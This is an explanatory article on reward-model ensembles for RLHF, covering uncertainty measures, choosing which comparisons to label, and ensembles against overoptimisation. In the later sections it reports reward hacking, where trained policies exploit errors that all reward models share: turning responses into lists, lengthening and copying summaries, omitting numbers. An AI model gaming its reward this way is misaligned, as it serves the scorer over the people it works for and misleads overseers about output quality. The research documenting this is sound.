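# Reward-model ensembles for language models: measuring uncertainty, varying outputs and choosing which comparisons to label

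## Reward models, ensembles and two kinds of uncertainty

Most people can pick the better of two answers to an open question, even though nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training language models, uses such choices. Developers collect them and train a second network, the reward model, to predict them. They then adjust the language model, called the policy during this training, until its responses score well with the reward model.

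The choices take a long time to collect. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, estimate that 100,000 of them, roughly the scale of an earlier summarisation project, would take more than four years of full-time work at five minutes each. It would help to know in advance which comparisons are worth labelling, and the natural candidates are those whose outcome the reward model has not yet learned to predict. An ordinary reward model provides no measure of this. The most common way to add one is to train several reward models for the same task, called an ensemble, and measure how much they disagree.

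### From comparisons to scores

A comparison consists of a prompt and two responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, takes an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. The prompt is a question about who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that this was as of its last update, and recommended checking a current source. The labeller chose the longer answer. The dataset records this choice but not the reason for it.

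A reward model usually starts life as a pretrained language model. The developer removes the output layer and keeps the rest, the backbone, which turns a prompt x and a response y into a long list of numbers (4,096 of them in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA). A small head on top turns the list into a single score, r(x, y). To get from scores to choices, nearly everyone uses a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

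p(y preferred to y′) = sigmoid(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A lead of 1.39 gives 0.8, and a lead of 2.20 gives 0.9. Training minimises the average, over all labelled comparisons, of

loss = −log sigmoid(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

where y⁺ is the response the labeller chose and y⁻ the one they rejected. If the chosen response leads by 2.20, the loss is 0.105. Equal scores cost 0.693, and a lead of 2.20 for the rejected response costs 2.303, so confident mistakes pull hardest on the weights.

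The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score for a given prompt changes no probability, and no number of comparisons can determine that constant. This is harmless for a single reward model. In an ensemble, however, two members can rank every response identically while one gives scores ten points higher than the other, and the spread of the raw scores would then make them appear to disagree. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) therefore adds a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing uncertainty estimates, does the same for its ensembles. Measuring disagreement on the predicted probabilities avoids the problem, because the constant has already cancelled.

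The scores can then steer the policy in either of two ways. Best-of-N sampling leaves the policy as it is: it draws N responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning changes the policy's weights so as to maximise

average of r(x, y) − λ · KL(policy ‖ reference model)

The KL divergence measures how far the policy has drifted from a reference model, usually the same language model before this stage, and λ sets how heavily that drift is penalized. Both procedures search for high-scoring responses, but a response can score high either because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. Searching harder turns up more overrated responses.

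### Why members that agree can come to disagree

The members of an ensemble have to differ in some way, whether in the random seed, the sample of training data, the head or the whole backbone. How much difference each of these makes has to be found by experiment. The South African example shows how members can still differ after training on the same labels.

The preferred answer there was correct, but it was also longer, more cautious, and written in full sentences. A reward model that responded mainly to accuracy would predict the label, and so would one that responded mainly to length. If most of the training comparisons share this confound, both models fit the data about equally well. Their predictions differ on a new prompt where a short correct answer is compared with a long wrong one. Gleave and Irving note more generally that many settings of a network's parameters give similar predictions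 on a finite training set but may give different predictions on inputs outside it.

Eisenstein and colleagues measured the effect by training 25 reward models, differing only in their random seeds, for each task and each of three model sizes. On held-out comparisons similar to the training data, the models performed almost equally well. With Reddit summaries, the 3-billion-parameter models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models whose backbones came from different pretraining runs each scored the same 16 responses, their top choices differed more than half the time. Some of those disagreements must be near-ties among good responses. Even so, the usual accuracy test had not revealed the disagreements, and they matter for best-of-N sampling because it uses the reward model to choose the top response.

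### Two kinds of uncertainty

A reward model's prediction can be close to 0.5 for different reasons. Epistemic uncertainty comes from too little data, and more labels would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the labels themselves. When two summaries are about equally good, a hundred labellers may split evenly, and asking another hundred will not change that. The appendix to *RewardUQ* explains that the Bradley-Terry formula treats each label as a weighted coin toss and the underlying reward function as fixed. All the aleatoric uncertainty is therefore in the toss, and any doubt about the scores is epistemic.

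Textbooks distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty by whether they can be reduced. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) argues against this criterion, but reducibility is still what matters when deciding where to spend a labelling budget.

Suppose an ensemble has four members, and each gives a probability that the left-hand response wins. All four give 0.5 on comparison A, but they give 0.1, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8 on comparison B.

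| | Comparison A | Comparison B |
|---|---|---|
| Members' probabilities | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.1, 0.9, 0.2, 0.8 |
| Average probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total entropy (of the average) | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Average entropy of the members | 0.693 | 0.413 |
| Mutual information (the difference) | 0 | 0.280 |
| Variance of the probabilities | 0 | 0.125 |

Entropy here is −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), with natural logarithms. It peaks at 0.693 when p is 0.5 and falls to zero when the outcome is certain. Both comparisons average 0.5, so both have the maximum total entropy. They differ in the next row. For A, each member's entropy is also 0.693, while for B the members' entropies are 0.325, 0.325, 0.500 and 0.500. Subtracting the members' average entropy from the total gives the mutual information, the standard measure of the epistemic part of the uncertainty.

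The mutual information is the amount a label is expected to reveal about which member is right. If all four members are initially considered equally likely to be right, each has a weight of 0.25. If B is then labelled and the left-hand response wins, Bayes' rule scales each weight in proportion to the probability that member gave to that result, and the new weights are 0.05, 0.45, 0.10 and 0.40. The entropy of the weights falls by 0.280, from 1.386 to 1.106, and it would fall by the same amount if the right-hand response won. On A, either label leaves every weight at 0.25, so the mutual information is zero.

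Variance gives the same result more simply. The label, scored 1 or 0, has a variance of 0.25 in both cases. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) describes how this variance splits into an aleatoric part, the average of p(1 − p) over the members, and an epistemic part, the variance of p across the members. For A, the aleatoric part is 0.25 and the epistemic part is 0; for B, both are 0.125.

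A single reward model cannot separate the two kinds of uncertainty. If it outputs 0.5 for both comparisons, we cannot tell from that number which is a real toss-up and which the model has not learned. Good calibration does not help, because a model can be right half the time on the comparisons it rates at 0.5 whether they are toss-ups or have a clear answer it has not learned. The first member of the ensemble above would do worse on its own. Its probability for B is 0.1, which looks confident, so a rule that selects low-confidence comparisons would send A to the labeller and skip B.

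Mutual information and variance can rank comparisons differently. Two members at 0.01 and 0.09 have the same variance as two at 0.46 and 0.54, but about six times the mutual information, because mutual information gives more weight to a given gap in probability when it is near 0 or 1. Mutual information also has known defects. For example, it does not reach its maximum under complete ignorance, and it is coarse when the ensemble has few members. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) show in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* that if every member of a finite ensemble is certain, mutual information can take only a handful of values. With four members that each output 0 or 1, the only possible values are 0, 0.562 and 0.693. In their image-classification experiments, the epistemic share of total uncertainty rose as they added members and fell to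 about 20% as they moved to the largest networks.

A more serious limit is that neither measure detects an error that all the members share. If all four members give 0.9 to a comparison that labellers would decide the other way, variance and mutual information are both zero even though the ensemble is wrong. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, call this shared error the invisible part of epistemic uncertainty. They studied ordinary language models predicting the next token, where they could estimate the invisible part from the loss that remained after averaging the members. They also found that two models that share the first half of their training lose about 63% of the disagreement that fully separate runs would show. Reward models built on one backbone share much more than half of their training, so they probably have the same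 problem, though the experiment did not test them. Disagreement between members shows that there is something left to learn, but it is best read as a lower bound on epistemic uncertainty because members can agree and still be wrong.

### Choosing what to label

In active learning, the learner chooses which examples get a label. *Query by Committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992) introduced the idea of choosing by disagreement. It proposed training a committee of learners on the same data and asking next about an input that half of them classify one way and half the other. Its simplest illustration is the game of high-low, where the learner locates a hidden number between 0 and 1 by asking whether it lies above or below a chosen point. Randomly chosen points increasingly fall outside the interval still in doubt, so the error shrinks only in inverse proportion to the number of questions.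 The error shrinks exponentially when each question halves the interval and so yields one bit of information. An input that splits the committee evenly approximates the halving question when that question can't be computed directly. A follow-up, *Information, Prediction, and Query by Committee* (Freund, Seung and colleagues, 1992), proved that two learners are enough for exponential improvement if the information gained per question stays above some positive bound.

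Those results assume noise-free answers, each of which permanently rules out some possibilities. Preference labels are noisy, which makes vote counts unreliable. Members at 0.49, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.51 split two against two, just as they do on comparison B, yet the mutual information is only about 0.0002. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) identified this problem and proposed choosing the input with the highest mutual information instead, a rule called BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement). In the paper's tests, which included three preference datasets, BALD clearly beat random choice. Vote counting was usually close behind, but did badly on an artificial dataset with a block of noisy points. The tests used Gaussian processes, a statistical method that yields a full distribution over possible answers. A handful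 of neural networks approximates such a distribution much more crudely, so these results may not carry over.

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reports that the most common selection rule for neural reward models is variance, which picks the comparison on which the ensemble members' predictions vary most. Other rules use the ensemble differently. Thompson sampling, for example, selects comparisons using the predictions of one member drawn at random. The test of any rule is whether it beats the random baseline of labeling the same number of comparisons drawn at random.

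### Diversity of members, queries and outputs

In work on ensembles, "diversity" can mean differences among the reward models (member diversity), among the comparisons sent for labelling (query diversity), or among the texts the policy writes (output diversity). More of one does not necessarily bring more of the others.

The variance and the mutual information measure diversity among the members. Diversity is not valuable in itself, since you can always produce it by making the members worse. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues added a training penalty that forced members to differ, disagreement rose at every model size, but the individual members worsened enough to cancel most of the benefit.

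An ensemble whose members are diverse can still choose redundant queries. BALD scores one candidate at a time and assumes the model is retrained after each label. *BatchBALD* (2019) notes that retraining a large network that often is impractical, so users generally take the top-scoring batch, adding up the individual scores and ignoring any overlap between candidates. If the members disagree about long answers to medical questions, the batch may contain fifty such comparisons, even though labelling the first few would have settled the rest. A random draw from a broad pool gives diverse queries without an ensemble, which is one reason random choice is hard to beat. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) treat the representativeness of queries as a separate aim from reducing epistemic uncertainty.

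Output diversity depends on the policy, and diversity among ensemble members doesn't necessarily affect it. The reinforcement-learning objective takes one score per response. If a developer averages the members' scores to get it, their disagreement is lost before training begins, and four reward models that disagree produce the same policy as four identical ones with the same average. Output diversity affects disagreement among members more directly. When a policy writes two nearly identical responses to a prompt, the backbone turns them into nearly identical lists of numbers, and an ordinary linear head gives them nearly equal scores whatever its weights are. Members that share the backbone will all put the probability close to 0.5, as on comparison A, and a label will reveal almost nothing about which of them is right. A policy with little output diversity can therefore leave a selection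 rule with no comparisons worth labelling, however diverse the members are.

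## The 2022 summarisation experiment: no gain over random choice

Choosing comparisons by disagreement had shown promise in simulated robotics and video games before anyone tried it on language models. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents on eight robotics tasks and seven Atari games without giving them the true reward. People watched two clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. An ensemble of three small reward models learned from those choices, each trained on its own random resample of the labelled comparisons. To choose new comparisons, the program drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed. Every model predicted a winner for each pair, and the program sent the labeller the pairs with the highest variance among the predictions.

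Christiano and colleagues tested this rule by replacing it with random choice and keeping the rest of the system the same. They used synthetic labels computed from the true reward. Each robotics task had 700 labels, with results averaged over five runs, and each Atari game had 5,500, with results averaged over three. They called the rule a crude approximation and noted that it made performance worse in some tasks. They published learning curves for each task but did not report how many tasks the rule improved. Gleave and Irving later read the results as showing that it helped in around three quarters of the tasks.

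In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) went back to picking clips at random. They explained that choosing clips by the 2017 uncertainty estimates had not improved on uniform sampling and had slowed the reward model's updates. Three of the six researchers had worked on the 2017 paper, and a fourth was Geoffrey Irving.

### The test on Reddit summaries

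Labelling takes far longer when people have to judge text. Contractors in the 2017 experiments answered a query in three to five seconds, whereas Gleave and Irving allow five minutes for a pair of summaries. Hurrying labellers is risky. Gleave and Irving cite an earlier project that collected 60,000 comparisons of summaries, but whose model learned to copy the opening sentences of each article. That team blamed time pressure, which they thought had led labellers to favour copied text as a quick way to be sure of accuracy. If a selection rule reduced the number of labels needed, labellers could take more care over each one.

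Gleave and Irving started every member from the same pretrained network, a small relative of DeepMind's Gopher language model. They replaced its final layer with a randomly initialised one, then fine-tuned the whole network on human comparisons, so the members could come to differ at every layer. The members also learned from different data. For each member, each comparison had an equal chance of getting a weight of 2 or 0, and that weight stayed fixed throughout training. Each member therefore learned from about half of the labelled comparisons, and any two members had about a quarter of all the comparisons in common.

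The data came from an earlier project on summarising Reddit posts, with 92,858 comparisons for training and 50,719 for testing. People had already labelled all of them, so instead of hiring labellers, Gleave and Irving hid the labels and revealed them on request. At each step the program drew 16 comparisons at random and picked one to reveal, until it had 4,096 labels. Gleave and Irving used reward models with 417 million parameters, and they ran each version of the experiment with five random seeds.

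The experiment compared four rules for choosing which comparisons to label. Random choice could select any of the 16. Uncertainty sampling selected the comparison whose predicted probability was closest to 0.5. The variance rule was much the same as in 2017. Thompson sampling selected the candidate to which one randomly drawn ensemble member gave the highest reward.

None of the three active rules significantly outperformed random choice, either after 1,024 labels or after 4,096. The same was true when Gleave and Irving tested the reward models on summaries of news articles, which were not in the training data.

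The variance rule's failure matters most, because it is the one method designed to improve accuracy on ordinary pairs. Gleave and Irving blame noisy labels for the failure of uncertainty sampling. In many datasets the labels are about equally noisy throughout, so ranking by total uncertainty comes close to ranking by epistemic uncertainty. With summaries, the noise varies a great deal from pair to pair and is often large enough to hide the epistemic uncertainty. Thompson sampling, as they used it, selects summaries that might be very good. This makes sense when searching for the best output, but there is no strong reason to expect it to improve accuracy on ordinary pairs.

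The test could also have missed a modest gain. With all 92,858 human labels, the 417-million-parameter model agreed with labellers on 61.8% of the Reddit test comparisons, with a 95% confidence interval of ±3 points over five seeds. Since guessing would score 50%, going from 4,096 labels to the full set could have added at most about 12 points, an average of at least 7,000 labels per point. A rule that gained one point might therefore have saved a good deal of labelling, but five seeds would probably have been too few to detect it.

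### Checking the uncertainty estimates directly

Gleave and Irving saw three possible reasons for the result. The ensemble's estimates of epistemic uncertainty might be poor, the rule might use good estimates badly, or the comparisons might all be about equally informative, in which case no rule could do much better than random choice.

These possibilities are hard to tell apart using human labels. If the ensemble gives the left-hand summary a probability of 0.6 and the labeller picks it, we can't tell whether 0.6 was right, because we don't know what share of people would pick that summary. So Gleave and Irving built an artificial labeller for which that share is known. They trained a reward model on the full set of human labels and treated its predictions as the truth. When this model gives a summary a probability of 0.7, the artificial labeller picks that summary 70% of the time. They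 then trained a new ensemble on a subset of the comparisons with these artificial labels.

The ensemble's error on a comparison can now be measured as the KL divergence between its predicted probabilities and the oracle's. If both give a probability of 0.5, the error is zero, even though nobody could predict the label. If the oracle's probability is 0.8 and the ensemble's is 0.6, the error is about 0.1. A good estimate of epistemic uncertainty should be high where this error is high. Gleave and Irving measured how closely the two matched with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two quantities give the same ranking of the comparisons and 0 when the rankings are unrelated.

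The correlation between the members' disagreement and error was 0.25 with 3 members and rose to 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained at most about 13% of the variation in error (0.36 squared). Larger reward models did modestly better. Giving each member its own half of the data seemed to help a little, but the difference was not statistically significant. Gleave and Irving concluded that active learning failed largely because the estimates were poor.

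The ensemble's total uncertainty, however, was well calibrated. When the averaged ensemble gave summaries a 70% chance of winning, they won about 70% of the time. In AXRP's *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* (2022), a podcast interview, the host asked how both findings could be true. Irving replied that "we are calibrated overall, but we've failed to do the separation", meaning between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. He called the paper a partial negative result.

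Even an ideal ensemble would score well below 1 on this test, so the 13% is only limited evidence that the ensemble performed poorly. The spread among members indicates how large an error is likely to be, but the actual error on a given comparison may happen to be small even when the spread is large. If the errors followed a normal distribution with the same spread as the distribution from which the members are drawn, and the variance differed moderately between comparisons (a standard deviation of 1 in its natural logarithm), the rank correlation between the members' variance and the squared error would be about 0.29 with 3 members and 0.44 with 42. The observed figures are lower, but not dramatically.

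The same calculation suggests that a much larger ensemble, one of the proposed remedies, may not be enough. Gleave and Irving extrapolate from the rising correlation that thousands of members might be. In the idealised case, the correlation rises because a larger ensemble measures the same spread more precisely, but 42 members already measure it well, so even infinitely many would raise the correlation only to about 0.45.

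A correlation of 0.36 should also have helped somewhat. If variance and error are both roughly bell-shaped after a suitable rescaling, the highest-variance comparison out of 16 would on average have a larger error than 68% of the pool, compared with 50% for a random pick. The variance rule therefore probably selected more comparisons that the ensemble had got wrong than random choice would have, but accuracy did not visibly improve. Weak estimates are part of the explanation, but there may be other causes.

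### The rule, the task and the pool

Gleave and Irving doubt that the selection rule alone was at fault, because the variance rule had worked in 2017. Ibarz and colleagues had dropped the same rule for lack of benefit, however, which weakens this argument. Clarke's Oxford master's dissertation, *Active Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment* (2019), provides better evidence. It tested seven explanations for the mixed 2017 results. On CartPole, a simple task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, Clarke tried four selection rules, including mutual information, and two ways of estimating uncertainty. None significantly reduced the number of labels needed compared with random choice. Picking ten comparisons at a time did make the mutual-information rule perform worse, presumably because the ten overlapped. On language data, too, a later experiment with Reddit summaries beat random choice using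 a rule that avoids redundant comparisons, so the selection rule can't be ruled out as a cause of the 2022 result.

The choice of task may matter more. Summarising is narrow compared with open-ended conversation, and Gleave and Irving accept that random choice may be unusually strong in summarising. Clarke's experiments show that the benefit of selecting comparisons can depend heavily on the task and the pool of comparisons. CartPole took only about 30 labels to solve, too few for the uncertainty estimates to become reliable. When Clarke filled half the pool with copies of a single comparison, random choice wasted labels on the copies, while the mutual-information rule was largely unaffected. In three runs on a small grid where the agent had to reach a goal next to a patch of lava, the rule also needed fewer labels than random choice. About 95% of clips from an untrained agent on that grid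 contained neither the goal nor the lava, so a random pair usually gave the reward model no useful information.

With Reddit summaries, unlike in the grid, almost any pair gives a reward model something to learn about what readers prefer, which leaves less to gain from choosing which pairs to label. Gleave and Irving propose measuring the largest possible gain directly, by greedily picking the comparisons that most improve accuracy on held-out data, but they did not run this test. If even that procedure barely beat random choice, the quality of the ensemble would hardly matter.

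They also warn that they may have missed a benefit because the program could only choose among pairs that someone had already collected. A system that could write new summaries might produce more informative pairs. The draw of 16 narrowed the choice further. If one comparison in a hundred were exceptionally informative, only about 15% of draws would contain one. Clarke had raised the same worry about the 2017 system, which chose from ten candidates per query.

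Ensemble disagreement can still beat random choice when the pool of comparisons is fixed. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) chose comparisons from recorded data on control tasks, such as steering a ball through a maze. It scored the resulting policies on a scale where 100 matches training on the true reward. Ensemble disagreement raised the score from 78.2 to 93.5 in one maze and from 71.6 to 86.4 in a larger one. It beat random choice in four of the five main tasks and lost in the fifth, which involved merging traffic, by 89.0 to 110.1. These scores are averages over only three seeds. Conversely, *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) reports little or no gain over random choice even when the policy writes new responses, though the selection rule it tested uses no ensemble.

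### Members that start from the same model

Gleave and Irving favour the explanation that the ensemble members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. Fine-tuning needs relatively few labels because the pretrained network already represents much of what matters in a text and only has to adjust. But if each copy adjusts only a little, the copies have little chance to diverge. Gleave and Irving conjecture a trade-off in which staying close to the pretrained model saves labels but also removes the disagreement that active learning would need to save more.

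The robot-control experiments fit this account. Christiano and colleagues used small networks that weren't built on a pretrained language model, and Shin and colleagues found that different random seeds alone produced a diverse set of reward functions. But robot control differs from summarisation in many other ways, including the noise in the labels, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of pretraining.

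General research on ensembles offers closer support. Networks fine-tuned from one checkpoint tend to settle in the same basin, a connected region of parameter settings where the loss is low. *To Stay or Not to Stay in the Pre-train Basin* (Sadrtdinov, Pozdeev and colleagues, 2023) reports that ensembles of such networks have limited diversity. Exploring the basin more thoroughly improved the ensembles, but leaving it lost the benefits of pretraining and made them worse, which is very close to the conjectured trade-off. *Deep Ensembles for Low-Data Transfer Learning* (2020) had already shown that, when labels are scarce, members from different pretraining runs make better ensembles than members that differ only in fine-tuning.

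*How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) reports that ensembles confined to one basin recovered much of the performance of a multi-basin ensemble after learning from the outputs of networks in other basins. A shared basin apparently has room for useful diversity, even if ordinary fine-tuning does not find it. But the method requires those other networks, so it offers little help to someone with a single pretrained model. None of these three works concerns reward models or the choice of what to label.

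Gleave and Irving's evidence for the conjecture is indirect, because they never compared their ensemble with one whose members were pretrained separately. In the AXRP interview, Irving said he thought the shared starting model was part of the problem but was not confident that it was the only cause.

Their main proposal is to pretrain several smaller models instead of one large one, or to build uncertainty into pretraining itself. Developers might hesitate to do either, given Irving's figures in the interview. DeepMind had only one copy of Chinchilla, its 70-billion-parameter language model. Even without new pretraining, an ensemble of ten members that each fine-tuned a fifth of its parameters would need about 280 gigabytes of memory for those parameters alone. Eisenstein and colleagues later showed that shared pretraining limits diversity among reward models, but more disagreement justifies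 the extra computing resources only if it helps developers choose better comparisons to label.

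## Do separately pretrained members disagree more usefully?

In 2023 Eisenstein and colleagues built the kind of ensemble that Gleave and Irving had wished for, with members from separate pretraining runs, and compared it with the ordinary kind. They wanted to know whether an ensemble could stop a policy from exploiting its reward model's mistakes, a failure known as reward hacking or overoptimisation. They tested whether sharing a pretrained model limits disagreement, as the 2022 conjecture holds, and whether the extra disagreement from separate pretraining reveals real errors. They did not test whether such an ensemble would choose better comparisons to label.

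### Five pretraining runs, five fine-tuning runs

Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained T5, a Google language model, from scratch five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times for each task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The pretraining runs used the same procedure and the same corpus of web text, but each had a different seed, which set its initial weights and the sample of text it saw. A "finetune ensemble" combines five reward models from the same pretraining run, and a "pretrain ensemble" combines five from different runs.

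Two of the three tasks used human comparisons, one of Reddit summaries and the other of replies from a digital assistant. In the third, the reward model judged whether a summary of a news article was consistent with the article.

The team used a larger T5 reward model in place of human raters. It was trained on the same comparisons as the ensemble members, so it might make the same mistakes. As a check, the team also prompted PaLM-2-Large, which had not been trained on those comparisons, to pick the better of two responses.

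To measure how much the members diverge, the team used one reward model to select the best of 64 Reddit summaries and scored the selection with the others. At 3 billion parameters, the selecting model's scores rose from 0.67 for a random summary to 2.88 for its top-scoring one. Scores from reward models from the same pretraining run rose 89% as much, and those from models from other runs rose 76% as much. Two models from the same run ranked the same summary highest 43% of the time, compared with 26% for two from different runs. At 220 million parameters, these rates of agreement were 59% and 30%. Larger models evidently diverge more through fine-tuning alone, which narrows the advantage of separate pretraining but does not remove it.

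As reinforcement learning went on, pairs of reward models agreed less on how to rank the policy's summaries, especially when the KL penalty was weak. Pairs from different pretraining runs agreed least. The first half of the conjecture, that a shared pretrained model suppresses disagreement, therefore holds at least for these models.

### What the extra disagreement gains

Averaging the members would gain little from the extra disagreement if it were only noise. The table gives win rates for best-of-N sampling, with 64 candidates for the Reddit task and 32 for the assistant task. Each ensemble ranks candidates by the plain average of its members' scores. The larger T5 model then judges the chosen output against the policy's output without any selection.

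| Task and size of reward model | Single reward model | Shared pretraining | Separate pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| Reddit, 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Reddit, 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Assistant, 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Assistant, 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Assistant, 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

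On Reddit summaries, separate pretraining more than doubled the gain from using an ensemble. When PaLM-2 judged the outputs, separate pretraining also had a significant advantage on the summaries but not on the assistant task, where both kinds of ensemble beat a single reward model.

It is less clear whether five small models work better than one large model with a comparable total number of parameters. Five separately pretrained 770-million-parameter models (3.85 billion in total) did about as well on Reddit as a single 3-billion-parameter model (85.0% against 85.3%) and slightly better on the assistant task. But five 220-million-parameter models (1.1 billion in total) did clearly worse on Reddit than a single 770-million-parameter model.

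In reinforcement learning, the benefit depended on how far the KL penalty let the policy drift. With a strong penalty (λ = 0.3), assistants trained on 3-billion-parameter reward models scored 0.76 with the larger T5 model, whether the reward came from one model or from the average of either ensemble. Differences appeared when the penalty was weak. The next table shows the results on the assistant task when the team halved an already small penalty.

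| Source of the reward | 770 million: λ = 0.05 → 0.025 | 220 million: λ = 0.05 → 0.025 |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 1.83 → 1.51 | 1.03 → −0.35 |
| Shared pretraining | 2.09 → 2.20 | 1.50 → 0.04 |
| Separate pretraining | 2.10 → 2.29 | 1.75 → 1.22 |

A score that falls as the policy becomes freer to pursue reward is a sign of overoptimisation. Either ensemble prevented the fall at 770 million parameters, and although neither did at 220 million, separate pretraining made it much smaller. On Reddit summaries with 3-billion-parameter reward models and the weakest penalty, the two ensembles scored almost the same, at 2.36 and 2.37, compared with 1.73 for a single model. Separate pretraining also made little difference to the factual summaries of news articles.

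### Combining the scores

The average is a risky way to combine scores, because one member that badly overrates a response can pull the whole ensemble up. Eisenstein and colleagues also tried the median, the minimum, and the mean minus the standard deviation. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested the minimum, which they call worst-case optimisation, and a rule called uncertainty-weighted optimisation, which subtracts a multiple of the variance:

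combined score = mean of the members' scores − λ · variance of the members' scores

This λ sets how heavily disagreement is penalized and is separate from the KL penalty. In the invented example below, one of the five members overrates response A, all five rate response B correctly, and all five overrate response C.

| Rule | A: 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 3.0 | B: 0.6 from all five | C: 3.0 from all five |
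|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.80 | 0.60 | 3.00 |
| Median | 0.30 | 0.60 | 3.00 |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.60 | 3.00 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | −0.30 | 0.60 | 3.00 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 0.19 | 0.60 | 3.00 |

The mean prefers A to B, and every other rule prefers B. No rule does anything about C.

In a simulation, Coste and colleagues tested ensembles of five reward models, mostly with 44 million parameters each. The members shared one pretrained model and differed only in the starting weights of the head and the order of the training data. A reward model with 7 billion parameters served as the true reward and labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. In one version of the experiment, the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among people. With flipped labels and up to 12,500 candidates per prompt, best-of-N sampling overoptimised the ensemble's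 mean score but not its minimum or variance-penalised score. Final performance under the ensemble rules was up to about 75% better than with a single reward model.

Overoptimisation was harder to control in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, the cautious rules reduced it but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 was enough to prevent it, whereas a single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably hurt performance. The variance penalty worked by limiting disagreement among the members. With flipped labels, their variance grew about 2.5-fold when the policy was trained on their mean reward, but only by about 20% when variance was penalised.

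Eisenstein and colleagues found much less difference between the rules. For Reddit summaries and separately pretrained members of 3 billion parameters, the mean won 90.0% of the time, the mean minus standard deviation 89.5%, the median 88.9% and the minimum 88.3%. The cautious rules did slightly better only with smaller reward models. Coste and colleagues used much smaller members, noisier labels and a far more intensive search, which all make it more likely that some member badly overrates the winner.

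Their simulation also couldn't reveal errors in the 7-billion-parameter model, because that model defined the truth. If it wrongly favored long answers, a policy that wrote long answers would count as a success. Eisenstein and colleagues, who used real human labels and examined what the trained policies wrote, were more pessimistic.

### Errors that every member shares

Lists are the clearest example. In the assistant data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses were in list format, so the labels were no evidence that people liked lists. Yet after reinforcement learning with each of three of the separately pretrained members as the reward model, roughly half the responses were lists. The same happened when the reward was the ensemble's average.

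Policies also exploited the reward models on the other tasks. Those trained on the Reddit ensemble wrote summaries twice as long as before and copied longer stretches of the post. Labellers had slightly preferred longer summaries, and training greatly exaggerated that preference. Policies trained for factual consistency learned to write short summaries and leave out numbers. Every member of that ensemble rewarded this, presumably because a vague statement is harder to contradict.

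Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles tend to estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate it far from their training data. During training, a policy moves away from that data into regions where the members can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

More members would not solve this. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split each member's error on a response into a part c that all members share and a part u that is the member's own. If these parts are independent and there are J members, then

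variance of the ensemble's average error = Var(c) + Var(u) / J

average disagreement = Var(u) · (J − 1) / J

The second formula doesn't include the shared error, so with five members and Var(u) = 1, disagreement is 0.8 whatever the value of Var(c). The variance of the ensemble's error, however, is 0.2 if Var(c) is 0 and 1.2 if Var(c) is 1.

Afrin and Shihab also prove that no formula can recover c from the scores alone. Suppose all five members give lists an extra point. Lists might really be a point better, or the members might all overrate them by a point. The scores are identical in both cases, so only outside evidence, such as a human label, can distinguish them. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that as an ensemble grows, a policy trained on its average score approaches the policy that the members' shared bias would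 produce.

Separate pretraining helps by moving some of the error from c, which the members share, to u, which differs between them. Averaging reduces u, and disagreement reveals it. Five pretraining runs with the same corpus and architecture can move only a limited amount of error.

### Later tests with different model families

In the 2023 experiments, the members' pretraining differed only in the seed. Developers can now build reward models on different companies' language models, which also differ in data and design.

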